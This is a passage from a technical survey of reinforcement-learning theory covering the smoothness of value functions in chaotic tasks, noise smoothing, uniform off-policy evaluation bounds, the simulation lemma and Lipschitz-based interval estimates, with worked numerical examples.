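Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, extended the result to random systems by using the expected distance between runs. Their extension covers changes of state under a fixed policy. They also calculated the constant explicitly and constructed a system in continuous time that meets their bound exactly. So for rewards proportional to the state, no tighter bound is possible given only the stretching rate, the discount and the size of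 the state space.

A function that satisfies a Hölder bound can be rough or smooth. For example, if every state gives the same reward, the return is constant no matter how chaotic the environment is. However, Harder and Peitz cite a proof of roughness for the logistic map, which moves a state x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 - x). If the reward is x and gamma is at least 1/2, the value function is not differentiable at any point. The map's Lyapunov exponent λ is log 2, so the roughness begins exactly where λ equals -log(gamma).

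### Fractal landscapes in simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues call the graph of such a return a fractal landscape, because new irregularities appear at every magnification. They first plotted the return against a policy parameter θ between 3.3 and 3.9, for a logistic map that moves the state s to θ × s × (1 - s). The curve became rougher as gamma rose, and it still fluctuated sharply even within a very small interval.

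They then studied standard simulated control tasks, using small neural networks with random weights as policies. To measure roughness, they sampled many sets of weights at a typical distance σ from a starting point and recorded the variance of the return. If the return is Lipschitz, this variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², so a plot of log variance against log σ has a slope of 2 or more. A Hölder exponent α below 1 can lower the slope to 2α.

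For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the slope was 1.98 with gamma at 0.9. For the acrobot, a two-part pendulum with a motor at the middle joint, the estimated exponent was only 0.43. If the formula for α holds exactly there, distances grow by about 28 per cent per step, and raising gamma to 0.99 would lower the exponent to about 0.04. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the return along the estimated gradient was almost a straight line with gamma at 0.8, rough at 0.9, and completely irregular at 0.99, which is a common setting.

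These graphs can't strictly show that the slope fails to exist, because Wang and colleagues added up only the first 1,000 rewards. With smooth dynamics, a finite sum like this always has a slope, though it can be too large to be useful. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) bound the Lipschitz constant of a return over T steps by a quantity that grows like (gamma × K)^T, where K is how much the environment and policy together can stretch distances in one step. If distances double each step and gamma is 0.99, this comes to about 5 × 10^29 after 100 steps. Ending episodes early therefore keeps the return Lipschitz in theory, but doesn't guarantee a bound small enough to use in practice.

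### What noise changes

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction estimated to raise the return, often work on these tasks anyway. One reason is that they usually add random noise to the actions during training. If two controllers' actions differ by h and both add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the TV between their action distributions is at most h/(2σ), so the TV bound becomes useful again. Maran and colleagues use this idea to prove a bound that is linear in the distance between actions, without assuming that the environment is smooth.

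On the ridge, a difference of one millionth in the constant push changed the return by 82.7 without noise, but can change it by at most 0.05 with noise at σ = 0.1. The difference shrinks because the noise soon knocks the ball off the crest even with no constant push, so that controller's return falls from 100 to about 4. The controller that pushes back also earned 100 without noise and still earns about 91 with it, so the returns under noise also distinguish the stable controller from the unstable one.

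Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied how more noise in the actions makes the landscape smoother but less faithful to the original. Averaging Q over Gaussian noise is mathematically equivalent to heat diffusion, with the variance of the noise corresponding to time, so fine irregularities fade first. In their experiments, the hopper learned to stand with σ at 0.05 or 0.5 but failed at 0.005 and at 5. The landscape was fractal around the initial policy but smooth around the successful one.

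The same averaging can smooth out the peak in return at a good policy. A simulated drone with two propellers flips over unless both produce equal force, so the return has a narrow peak at the best policy even though the system is not chaotic. When Wang and colleagues started training at that policy, performance dropped after one round and never recovered.

Training doesn't always find a stable policy. *GIFT* (2026) reports that Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, produced chaotic motion when trained on reward alone. Fine-tuning for stability reduced the Lyapunov exponent about tenfold for both this algorithm and PPO. If λ falls from log 2 to a tenth of that, with gamma still at 0.99, α rises to 0.145. Making the parameter change a million times smaller then reduces the bound to about 13 per cent of its original value, instead of 82 per cent.

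Rudd-Jones and colleagues show that the distribution of returns is Lipschitz in the starting state if gamma times the stretch in Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions is below 1. They argue that noise makes this condition common in practice, though fully deterministic chaotic systems don't meet it. But noise doesn't always reduce the stretch. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means, so adding noise to the ball's position after each step wouldn't remove the doubling.

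### When the return changes faster than the critic

Non-Lipschitz returns also make it harder to train the critic, which has to learn new values after every policy update. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, point out that a small policy step of size β can change the true return by an amount of order β^α, while a training step of the same size changes the critic's output only in proportion to β. They conclude that the critic needs a number of training steps proportional to β^α/β for each policy step. If α is 0.5, this ratio is 100 when both step sizes are 0.0001 and 1,000 when both are 0.000001.

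They tested this on five simulated robots with vanilla policy gradient, a basic method with no trust region and one policy update per batch of data. With 50 or more critic steps per update, it roughly matched PPO on three robots and outperformed it on the other two, Ant and Humanoid. Standard PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch, repeatedly violated its limit on probability ratios. A version with one pass stayed within the limit but performed worse.

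This is good evidence that inaccurate critics limited the basic method's performance, and that trust regions explain less of PPO's success on these tasks than its theory implies. It is weaker evidence that fractal landscapes were the cause, because the Hölder formula gives only an upper bound on the change in return, and extra training could help an inaccurate critic for many other reasons. The comparison also used PPO's default settings, and PPO did much better on Ant and Humanoid with larger batches and fewer passes. The paper's conclusion covers only continuous control, so it does not settle how much trust regions matter for language models.

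### Changing the reward instead of the policy

Values respond much more predictably to changes in the reward. If no reward changes by more than r, no policy's value can change by more than r/(1 - gamma), the effective horizon times r. Because this bound applies to every policy, it also applies to the optimal value, even if a different policy becomes optimal. It holds in chaotic environments too, since proving it doesn't require comparing different states. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) starts from this standard result.

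The optimal policy can still jump when two actions tie, because an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make either one strictly better. To prove this, Xu adds a small ε to the Q-value of one tied action and uses the Bellman equation in reverse to find rewards that produce the new values. No reward has to change by more than (1 + gamma) × ε. If the old policy chose evenly among m tied actions and the new one always takes the favoured action, the TV distance between them in that state is (m - 1)/m, which is at least 1/2 however small ε is. Xu also proves that the optimal policy changes continuously as long as each state has a single best action, both for the original reward and for all rewards close to it.

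Such a jump matters little for the return. If no reward changes by more than r, the old optimal policy's return under the new rewards is within 2r/(1 - gamma) of the best possible. The jump matters more for behavior that the reward doesn't measure. Xu's main example is a language model rewarded only for correct final answers. Sound reasoning and an invented justification get the same reward if they lead to the same answer, so a slight change in the reward can determine which one the optimal policy produces. A small length penalty could likewise switch the optimal policy from long answers to short ones. Trained models only approximate optimal policies, so the theorem doesn't show that real models jump this sharply.

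Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for choosing actions more randomly, makes the policy Lipschitz in the reward. With two actions and a bonus weight of 0.1, an action whose regularised Q-value is higher by 0.001 gets a probability of 50.25 per cent, instead of the 100 per cent it would get without the bonus. But the agent also keeps taking worse actions, and one whose Q-value is lower by 0.1 still gets a probability of 27 per cent.

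## Estimating the value of every policy from one dataset

Trust-region and Hölder bounds limit how much the true return can change from one policy to another. An agent with only a fixed dataset has to choose a policy by its estimated return, so it needs a bound on the estimation error that holds uniformly over all policies instead.

### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Suppose 1,000 policies each have a true return of 50, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 1,000 errors averages about 3.2, so the highest estimate averages about 53.2. This overestimate averages about 1.5 for ten policies and 4.9 for a million.

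The choice does no harm here because all the policies are equally good. If instead one policy is worth 50 and the other 999 are worth 48, the agent picks the best one only about 12 per cent of the time. Testing the chosen policy on data that wasn't used to choose it gives an unbiased estimate of its return, but by then the agent has usually picked one of the worse policies.

If a uniform bound guarantees that no policy's estimate is off by more than e, the policy with the highest estimate has a true return within 2e of the best. The best policy's estimate is at least its true return minus e. The chosen policy's estimate is at least as high, and its true return is at most e below its estimate. With e = 1, a policy worth 50 and a policy worth 48 can both have an estimate of 49, so the worse one could be chosen. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds that the best option is always chosen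 if it leads the second best by more than 2e.

For a finite list of policies, we can combine bounds for single policies into a uniform bound. If there are N policies and the total chance of failure must stay below 5 per cent, it is enough for each bound to fail with probability at most 5 per cent divided by N. Under a standard inequality for averages, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of N, so 1,000 policies take about 2.9 times as much data as one. But even small problems have far more policies than that. With 20 states, two actions and ten steps, there are 2 to the power 200 deterministic policies if the action can depend on the step as well as the state. Covering them all this way takes about 39 times as much data as covering one.

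### One model for all policies

A simple way to estimate a new policy's return is importance sampling, which averages the total rewards of the recorded runs, giving more weight to those the new policy would produce more often. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses an environment with one state and two actions to show how wasteful this can be. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks actions at random, and the new policy always picks the first. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded run in a million follows the new policy throughout, and all the others get zero weight. Yet a few hundred recorded steps would be enough to estimate each action's reward.

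Yin and colleagues avoid this waste by building an empirical model of the environment. If the dataset contains 200 cases of an action in some state, and 50 of them led to state B, the model gives B a probability of 0.25. The model's rewards are averages of the recorded ones. A computer can then calculate any policy's return in the model, so the same data can be used to evaluate every policy.

In their setting, each run lasts H steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The policy that collected the data must have some chance of reaching every state that any policy can reach and trying every action there. Coverage is measured by d_m, the smallest probability, over all steps, actions and reachable states, that this policy is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. With S states, all reachable at every step, and A actions,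 d_m cannot exceed 1/(S × A). Data from a walker that never steps off the ledge fail this condition, so a bound would need other assumptions, such as smoothness.

The table shows how many recorded runs are enough to keep the error in the estimated value of every policy in a class below ε with high probability. The empirical optimum is the policy with the highest return in the empirical model. The last column gives the number of runs for ten steps, 20 states, two actions, the best possible coverage and ε = 1, where returns can be as high as 10. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between the numbers mean much.

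| Policies covered | Runs needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | H² / (d_m ε²) | 4,000 |
| Policies near the empirical optimum | H³ / (d_m ε²) | 40,000 |
| All deterministic policies | H³ S / (d_m ε²) | 800,000 |
| All policies | H⁴ S / (d_m ε²) | 8,000,000 |

The figure for deterministic policies follows from the argument for finite lists. There are A to the power H × S such policies, and the logarithm of that number multiplies the data needed for one policy by about H × S. There are infinitely many policies that act at random, so Yin and colleagues use a different proof, which multiplies the data needed by a further factor of H. That extra factor is avoidable because a policy's true and estimated returns both change linearly when its action probabilities change in one state at one step. The largest error therefore always occurs at some deterministic policy, and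 the bound for deterministic policies covers the random ones too.

Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate the value of every deterministic policy with fewer than about H³/(d_m ε²) runs. By the 2e argument, a method that could would also find a near-best policy from less data than that task requires. This lower bound doesn't include the factor S, so it left open whether that factor was necessary.

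*Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2021) assumes that transition probabilities are the same at every step, so an estimator can pool data from all steps. It shows that methods that estimate these probabilities need at least about H²S/(d_m ε²) runs to cover all deterministic policies, while H²/(d_m ε²) runs are enough to cover policies near the empirical optimum.

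When transitions vary from step to step, estimating the values of all policies near the empirical optimum at once takes about H times as much data as estimating the value of a single policy. Doing so for all deterministic policies takes H × S times as much. In the example, these factors are 10 and 200.

### Why bad policies are the expensive ones

Yin and Wang prove their lower bound using policies that fit the errors in the data. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, and the dataset records 10,000 outcomes. In each state, the agent can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 0. A policy that takes the action worth 1 in only 50 states, chosen in advance, has a true value of 0.5, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.005.

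If a policy collects the reward only in states that happen to come up too often in the data, its errors all have the same sign. They add up to the whole TV distance between the estimated and true distributions, so its estimate is about 0.04 too high. With S possible next states and n observations, this distance shrinks like the square root of S/n, whereas the error for a policy fixed in advance shrinks like the square root of 1/n. Estimating every policy to the same accuracy therefore takes about S times as much data.

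The best policy collects the reward in every state, so its value is exactly 1 in both the model and reality, however wrong the model's individual probabilities are. A policy close to the best can pass up the reward in only a few states, so the model's estimate of its value can be only slightly wrong.

The general proof for near-optimal policies also relies on a single reference, the value function of the empirical optimum. The model has to predict the average of this function accurately, and nearby policies have nearly the same values. But the reference comes from the same data as the model, so the two may not be independent. If transitions vary by step, the values from the next step onwards are independent of the current step's errors because they depend only on later data. This independence fails when transitions are the same at every step. Yin and Wang restore it by replacing one state,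 in the proof, with a dead end that gives a fixed sequence of rewards, chosen so that the true optimal values stay the same.

In the 2020 paper, a policy is "near" the empirical optimum only if its value in the model is within (√H)/S of the optimum's in every state and at every step, which is about 0.16 in the example. The 2021 paper relaxes this to √(H/S), or about 0.71. A planning program can therefore stop slightly short of the model's optimum and still have the guarantee. A user can check either condition because both depend only on the model.

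Yin and colleagues checked the dependence on H in a two-state environment with 2,048 recorded runs. The error for a fixed policy grew in proportion to H, and the loss from following the empirical optimum grew like H to the power 1.5, as the theory predicts. They could not measure the largest error over all policies because there were too many to evaluate.

The same dataset can also serve several reward functions. Yin and Wang show that finding a good policy for each of K reward functions multiplies the amount of data needed by only about log K. Handling every possible reward function multiplies it by a factor of S, the same as covering every policy.

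### The simulation lemma

An older way to get a uniform bound starts from the model's accuracy. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma, which shows that a model with small enough errors gives nearly correct values for every policy.

Suppose a task has no fixed end, a discount gamma, and known rewards between 0 and 1. Let m be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, over all states and actions. For a given policy, let V be its true value function, V' its value function in the model, and D the largest gap between V and V' in any state. By the Bellman equation, the gap in each state is gamma times the difference between the average of V over the true next states and the average of V' over the model's next states.

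We can get from one average to the other in two moves. Replacing the true distribution with the model's changes the average of V by at most m/(1 - gamma), because V lies between 0 and 1/(1 - gamma). Replacing V with V' then changes it by at most D. So

D ≤ gamma × m / (1 - gamma) + gamma × D,

which rearranges to

D ≤ gamma × m / (1 - gamma)².

The argument works for any policy, so the same bound holds for all of them. If the model's rewards are also off by up to r, the bound grows by r/(1 - gamma).

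Suppose a model of the ledge wrongly gives the careful walker a 1 per cent chance of slipping off at each step. With gamma at 0.99, the lemma limits the error in the value estimate to at most 99. The actual error is 49.7, because the careful walker does as badly in the model as the careless walker does in reality.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain the slack. The derivation allows a fresh 1 per cent of probability to go astray at every step, which after 100 steps adds up to all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. After t steps it is at least (1 - m)^t, so the expected rewards at that step differ by at most 1 - (1 - m)^t. Adding these differences up with the discount gives

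D ≤ 1/(1 - gamma) - 1/(1 - gamma × (1 - m)).

For the faulty model of the ledge, the new bound is 49.7, exactly the true error. Lobel and Parr prove that no tighter bound is possible, using a two-state example that works like the ledge. With m at 0.1, the old bound is 990, almost ten times the highest possible return, while the new one is 90.8. With m at 0.0001, the bounds are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.98. So guaranteeing accuracy to within 1 still requires a model with almost no errors.

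Evaluating policies with the lemma therefore takes a lot of data. In the setting of Yin and colleagues, it requires H⁴S²/(d_m ε²) runs, or 160 million in the example, while their direct analysis for deterministic policies requires 800,000. The direct analysis does not require the model to be close to the truth in TV, and many possible transitions may never appear in the data.

According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time because of the squared effective horizon. The survey also gives a version of the lemma that measures model error only on the data distribution. This error is much easier to keep small, but the bound then has a second term for how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

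Another way to avoid accumulating errors is to predict the final reward without simulating the intermediate steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* compares this approach with simulation for tasks with a final score between 0 and 1. If a simulator has a TV error of 0.01 per step for 50 steps, its value estimates can be off by 0.5, so choosing the candidate with the highest estimate could lose the entire score. Choosing with a direct predictor that is within 0.1 for every candidate loses at most 0.2. This advantage depends on the predictor being accurate for every candidate, which is again a uniform bound.

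### Training simulators for the policies they will test

Developers usually train a simulator to minimise its average prediction error on recorded data. An agent trained in that simulator seeks high returns and may find them in the few places where the simulator is wrong. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) propose training the simulator to minimise the uniform error instead, which is the largest gap, over all policies of interest, between the return in the simulator and the return in reality.

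The new objective can favour a simulator that predicts less accurately. Suppose a television in the background shows static that doesn't affect rewards or anything else. A simulator that leaves out the static gets much of the scene wrong but still estimates every policy's return correctly.

Finding the policy with the largest gap is hard, so Dann and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity that is easier to maximize. A policy's gap is a discounted sum over the steps it takes in the real environment, where each term is the effect of one wrong prediction on the value of the next state. If the simulator's value functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, each term is at most gamma × L times the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true next states. Dann and colleagues define the Error-MDP as the real environment with this distance as its reward. No policy's gap exceeds gamma ×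 L times the highest return in the Error-MDP, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for policies that expose the simulator's faults.

We can test this on the faulty model of the ledge, with the distance between on and off the path set to 1. The careful walker collects an error reward of 0.01 at each step, for a discounted total of 1. The simulator's value function falls by 50.25 from the path to the drop, so the bound is 0.99 × 50.25 × 1 = 49.7, which is again exact. A walker that steps off at once collects no error reward, and its value in the simulator is correct. The bound is looser when some errors raise the return and others lower it, because the errors cancel in the return but add up in the Error-MDP. The bound also requires Lipschitz value functions, which chaotic tasks may not have.

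Their algorithm trains a second network to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, retrains the simulator to remove the difference, and gathers new real data where the difference is large, so it needs continued access to the real environment, which an offline learner lacks. For a fixed dataset, the guarantee contains a coverage constant, which is the largest ratio, over all policies and state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If some policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, this constant is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

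Dann and colleagues first tested prediction on five simulated control tasks, with initial data that mostly avoided difficult situations such as contact with the ground. In these difficult situations, the new method's errors were 1.55 to 2.2 times smaller than a standard simulator's. On the pendulum task, its average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because it lost some accuracy in easy situations. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, since the standard simulator trained only on the initial data.

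In a fairer test, each method had a million steps in the real environment, and new policies then trained entirely inside the finished simulators. These policies came close to the best real return on all four tasks with the new method, but failed on three with the standard method. The standard method had gathered its data by pursuing reward, so this is good evidence for gathering data where a simulator is wrong. It is weaker evidence about the training objective, which changed at the same time. Neither test measured the largest gap over all policies.

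### When the states do not fit in a table

When there are too many states to list in a table, as with a robot or a patient, researchers estimate Q with a function from a chosen class, such as linear functions of a few features or the functions a neural network can represent. A common method, fitted Q-evaluation, computes a target for each recorded step by adding the reward to gamma times the current estimate of the value from the next state onward. It then fits a new function to all the targets and repeats.

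This can diverge even with unlimited data and a class that contains the true Q-function. One example is an environment with two states, no rewards, and a single action that always leads to state 2. The class consists of functions that give state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w, so it contains the right answer, w = 0. With gamma at 0.99, the target for both states is 1.98w. If the data contain both states equally often, the best fit multiplies w by 1.188 each round.

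The method fails because the only function in the class that gives both states the same value is zero, so the targets lie outside the class. Jiang and Xie describe the usual remedy, which is to assume Bellman completeness, meaning that the targets computed from any function in the class also form a function in the class. Enlarging the class can break this assumption, so a bigger network is not necessarily safer.

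With completeness, they bound the error of a related method by a constant times

V_max/(1 - gamma) × √(C × log(F)/n),

leaving out the failure probability. Here V_max is the highest possible return, F the number of functions in the class, n the number of recorded steps, and C the largest ratio between the policy's visits to a state and action and their frequency in the data. The number of states no longer appears. The bound is for one policy, but it extends to a list of N policies by adding log N to log F, provided the assumptions hold for each of them.

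Some results described as uniform cover only one policy. In *Variance-Aware Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2021), Min, Zhou and colleagues get tighter bounds for linear functions by giving less weight to transitions after which the value varies more. What they call uniform convergence is uniform over states and actions for a single target policy.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) studies policy evaluation without completeness, when the data cover everything that any policy would visit. Earlier work had shown that even when the function class contains the target policy's Q-function, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the class contains every policy's Q-function, the amount needed can still grow with the number of states.

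Tkachuk and colleagues prove that a polynomial amount of data is enough if every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features, the data consist of complete runs, and the learner knows the policy that produced them. In some states, the choice of action hardly affects the return under any policy. Features that describe Q well in such a state can miss differences in its immediate rewards and next states, which breaks completeness. Complete runs let the method skip these states by following the recorded run to the next state where the choice matters.

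The theorem requires about C⁵H⁷d³/ε² runs, where C now covers all policies. With C = 2, ten steps, ten features and ε = 1, this comes to 320 billion runs. The theorem therefore shows the problem is solvable in principle but doesn't provide a practical method.

The guarantee also covers only one policy at a time. Tkachuk and colleagues point out that applying fitted Q-evaluation to every deterministic policy brings the logarithm of the number of policies into the bound, and this logarithm is proportional to the number of states. To find a good policy, they avoid this by estimating the optimal Q-function directly, which takes about C³H⁷d³/ε² runs. They know of no computationally efficient way to do so, and the result does not include accurate estimates for all the other policies.

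## Bounding the value of an untried policy by assuming smoothness

Methods that need examples of every action fail when a policy takes an action that isn't in the data. One option is to assume that similar actions, or the same action in similar situations, have similar values. Given a Lipschitz constant, the results for tried actions then give an interval for the value of an untried one.

### The dose example

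Suppose a clinic has tried doses 0, 1 and 2 of a drug on large groups of similar patients. The mean outcomes were 5, 6 and 4, where higher is better. A new policy would give everyone dose 3.

Suppose the mean outcome changes by at most 2 per unit of dose. Dose 2 is one unit away from dose 3, so the mean outcome at dose 3 must be between 2 and 6. Dose 1 is two units away and gives a range of 2 to 10, and dose 0 is three units away and gives -1 to 11. The mean at dose 3 must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 2 and 6. If the mean can change by up to 4 per unit instead, the same calculation gives 0 to 8.

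The choice of dose can depend on the constant. If the constant is 2, dose 3 cannot be better than dose 1, which has a mean of 6, but if the constant is 4, it might be.

Data can show that a constant is too small, but not that it is large enough. Here the mean falls by 2 between doses 1 and 2, which rules out a constant of 1. However, the data do not limit how steeply the curve could change after dose 2. For example, the expression x(x - 1)(x - 2) is zero at all three tried doses and 6 at dose 3. If we add ten times this expression to a curve that fits the data, the new curve fits just as well but predicts a value 60 higher at dose 3. Larger groups would make the three means more precise but would not exclude such curves.

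On the ledge, a constant that is too small leads to a serious error. Data from the careful walker show that staying is worth 100. If the distance between staying and stepping off is 1, and we assume a constant of 10, we would conclude that stepping off is worth at least 90. It is actually worth 1, and nothing in the careful walker's data contradicts the assumption. A constant of 99 is large enough, but the interval then runs from 1 to 100, the highest possible return, so we learn almost nothing from it.

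### Lipschitz value iteration

In the dose example, each decision has one immediate outcome. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to tasks with many steps, where the value of an action also depends on what the policy does later.

Tang and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic, although the policy may be random, so each recorded step gives an exact Bellman equation. If x_i is a recorded pair of state and action, and r_i its reward, then Q(x_i) must equal r_i plus gamma times the policy's average Q-value in the next state. Many functions satisfy all these equations. Tang and colleagues keep only those with a Lipschitz constant of at most η, and the lowest and highest returns that these functions imply are the ends of the interval. If the true Q-function has a Lipschitz constant of at most η, it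 is one of these functions, so the interval contains the true return.

To find the upper end, their algorithm stores an upper limit q_i for each recorded pair and repeats two updates:

U(x) = the smallest value, over all recorded pairs j, of q_j + η × distance(x, x_j)

q_i = r_i + gamma × average of U over the policy's actions in the next state

The first update extends the limits to untried actions, as in the dose example, and the second applies the Bellman equation. The lower limit uses the largest value of q_j - η × distance instead.

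The starting limits also come from the Bellman equation. Let D_i be the average distance from x_i to the next state and action. The next Q-value is on average at most η × D_i above Q(x_i), so Q(x_i) ≤ r_i + gamma × (Q(x_i) + η × D_i). Rearranging gives

Q(x_i) ≤ (r_i + gamma × η × D_i) / (1 - gamma).

From this start, the first round cannot raise any limit, because U is the smallest of several values, one of which was used to derive the starting limit. After that, reducing the limits at the recorded pairs can only reduce U or leave it unchanged, and the same then holds for the limits in the next round. The interval therefore never widens, and a user can stop after any round and still have a valid interval.

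Here is an example with one action, gamma = 0.9 and η = 2. A recorded step starts at position 0, earns 1 and ends at position 0.1. This record alone bounds the value of position 0 between 8.2 and 11.8. A second record starts at position 0.12, earns 1.1 and stays there, so the value of position 0.12 is exactly 11. Position 0.1 is 0.02 away, so its value is between 10.96 and 11.04. The first record's Bellman equation then bounds the value of position 0 between 10.86 and 10.94.

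Tang and colleagues prove that, for every policy whose Q-function has a Lipschitz constant of at most η, the interval's width is at most 2 × η × ε / (1 - gamma). Here ε is the largest distance from any possible state-action pair to the nearest recorded one. Because the environment is deterministic, the intervals for all these policies are valid at the same time, which makes the bound uniform. It doesn't require the data to contain every action.

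Guaranteeing a narrow bound can still take a lot of data. With η at 2 and gamma at 0.95, a width of 1 requires a recorded pair within ε = 0.0125 of every possible pair. Halving ε takes about twice as much data in one dimension and about 64 times as much in six.

The method also fails if the environment is random. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability. A single record contains only one outcome, and the algorithm would treat it as certain. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that a deterministic environment removes the problem that earlier confidence intervals were meant to solve. Another doubted that much of the work could extend to random transitions without substantial further assumptions.

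### Tests on a pendulum and an HIV simulator

Tang and colleagues first built an environment where they knew the true Q-function and its constant, 2. They recorded 30 runs of 100 steps. Each round of the full algorithm compares every recorded step with every other, which is slow, so they also tried updating a random 500 of the 3,000 steps per round. The resulting interval was valid and almost as tight as the full algorithm's. This was an easy test for a method based on smoothness, because the distance between two runs under the evaluated policy shrinks by a factor of about five at each step. In chaotic tasks, that distance grows.

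On a simulated pendulum, they compared their lower bound with one from importance sampling. Their bound was 34 per cent of the true value with four runs, 70 per cent with ten and 85 per cent with 30. The importance-sampling bound stayed at about zero, because over 100 steps almost every run's weight is tiny. Importance sampling also works in random environments and needs no Lipschitz constant, so the comparison mostly shows how much the extra assumptions tighten the bound when they hold.

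It is less clear that they held on the pendulum. Tang and colleagues measured distance there using features from a neural network trained to predict Q, and set the constant at about twice the norm of the network's last-layer weights. Those weights show how steep the network's predictions are, but the true Q-function could be steeper.

The HIV simulator describes a patient by six measurements and offers four drug choices. Here the constant was 40, and Tang and colleagues lowered gamma to 0.75 to keep it reasonable. The effective horizon was therefore only four steps, which is short for planning a course of treatment.

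### One-step decisions without overlap

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, study single-step decisions with possibly random outcomes, such as which article to show a website visitor. The new policy might take actions for some people that the old policy never takes for them. They assume smoothness across people rather than actions, so two people with similar characteristics must have similar expected outcomes from the same action.

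The method splits the new policy's value into two parts. For actions the old policy had some chance of taking, ordinary reweighting gives an estimate. For the rest, the method computes an interval. In the dose example, if the constant is 2, a policy that gives half the patients dose 1 and half dose 3 has a value between 4 and 6, because only the value for the half given dose 3 is uncertain.

The lower end of the interval comes from a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. For each person i, the program chooses an expected outcome t_i. It minimises the new policy's average outcome over the people without data for the action, subject to two conditions:

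- t_i and t_j differ by at most L × distance(i, j) for every two people
- t_j equals the fitted mean outcome for everyone with data

A second program maximises the same average to find the upper end.

General-purpose solvers can take time proportional to n⁵ for n people, but this problem has a simple exact solution. The lowest possible t_i is the maximum, over all people j with data, of j's fitted mean minus L × distance(i, j). Other people without data never tighten this limit, because a route from j to i through a third person is at least as long as the direct one and so allows at least as large a change. The calculation therefore takes time proportional to n². This shortcut fails if we also assume that outcomes rise with some characteristic, because a person without data can then add information. It also fails in tasks with many steps, where Tang and colleagues need repeated rounds because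 limits at untried actions affect the limits at recorded ones through the Bellman equation.

Khan and colleagues prove that their interval converges to the sharp bounds, the narrowest interval that the smoothness assumption would allow with unlimited data. No other method can converge much faster in the worst case, but convergence is slow. With five characteristics, halving the mean squared error requires about 11 times as much data.

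Khan and colleagues tested the method on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose the featured article at random. The old policy showed any article to users who scored above 0.5 on one characteristic, and only a promising half of the articles to everyone else. They simulated this policy by discarding visits that did not fit it. The new policies lowered the threshold, so they sometimes showed articles to users who could never have seen them under the old policy.

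When the new threshold was 0.25, the intervals with L = 1 were 73.5 per cent narrower than intervals that assume only that click rates lie between 0 and 1. When it was 0.4, they were 91.5 per cent narrower. The fitted model's own estimates of the new policies' click rates were too high. Khan and colleagues also estimated these rates directly from the discarded visits, and the intervals consistently overlapped the 95 per cent confidence interval of that direct estimate only for the larger values of L.

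On another dataset, an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues gave intervals that were 43 to 58 per cent wider. They designed that method to choose a policy rather than evaluate one. If every policy's lower limit is too low by the same amount, the best choice stays the same, but the estimate of its value is wrong.

Khan and colleagues' intervals do not account for sampling error. The lower limit is a maximum over many reference people, and a small change in the data can change which person sets it, so the usual formulas for confidence intervals do not apply. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, avoid this problem for policies that shift people's exposure to several substances at once. For each combination that the data hardly cover, they use a single reference point slightly inside the well-covered region.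 This makes the interval somewhat wider but lets them calculate its sampling error. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) also accepts wider bounds so that sampling error can be calculated, replacing abrupt limits with smooth ones that always contain them.

Koo and colleagues applied their method to pesticide exposure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to five of the seven pesticide classes had correlations between 0.70 and 0.88, so a policy that reduces only one of them can create combinations of exposures that hardly any of the women experienced. For one such policy, the standard analysis and the new method led to different conclusions about whether it would affect hypertension risk.

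### Choosing the constant

Both methods need a constant that can't be determined from the data alone. Tang and colleagues start from an upper bound on this constant, R / (1 - gamma × L), where R and L are the Lipschitz constants of the rewards and transitions. If gamma × L is below 1, the bound holds for the optimal policy and for any policy that chooses actions in the same way in every state. They estimate R and L from the steepest changes in the data. These estimates can be too low but never too high, and when gamma × L is close to 1, a small error in L greatly changes the bound.

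Their algorithm can detect some constants that are too small. If an upper limit ever falls below a lower limit, no function with that constant fits the data, so they raise η by 10 per cent and start again. In their experiments, the first value they tried usually passed this check. Passing shows only that some function with that constant fits the data, and the true Q-function may be steeper.

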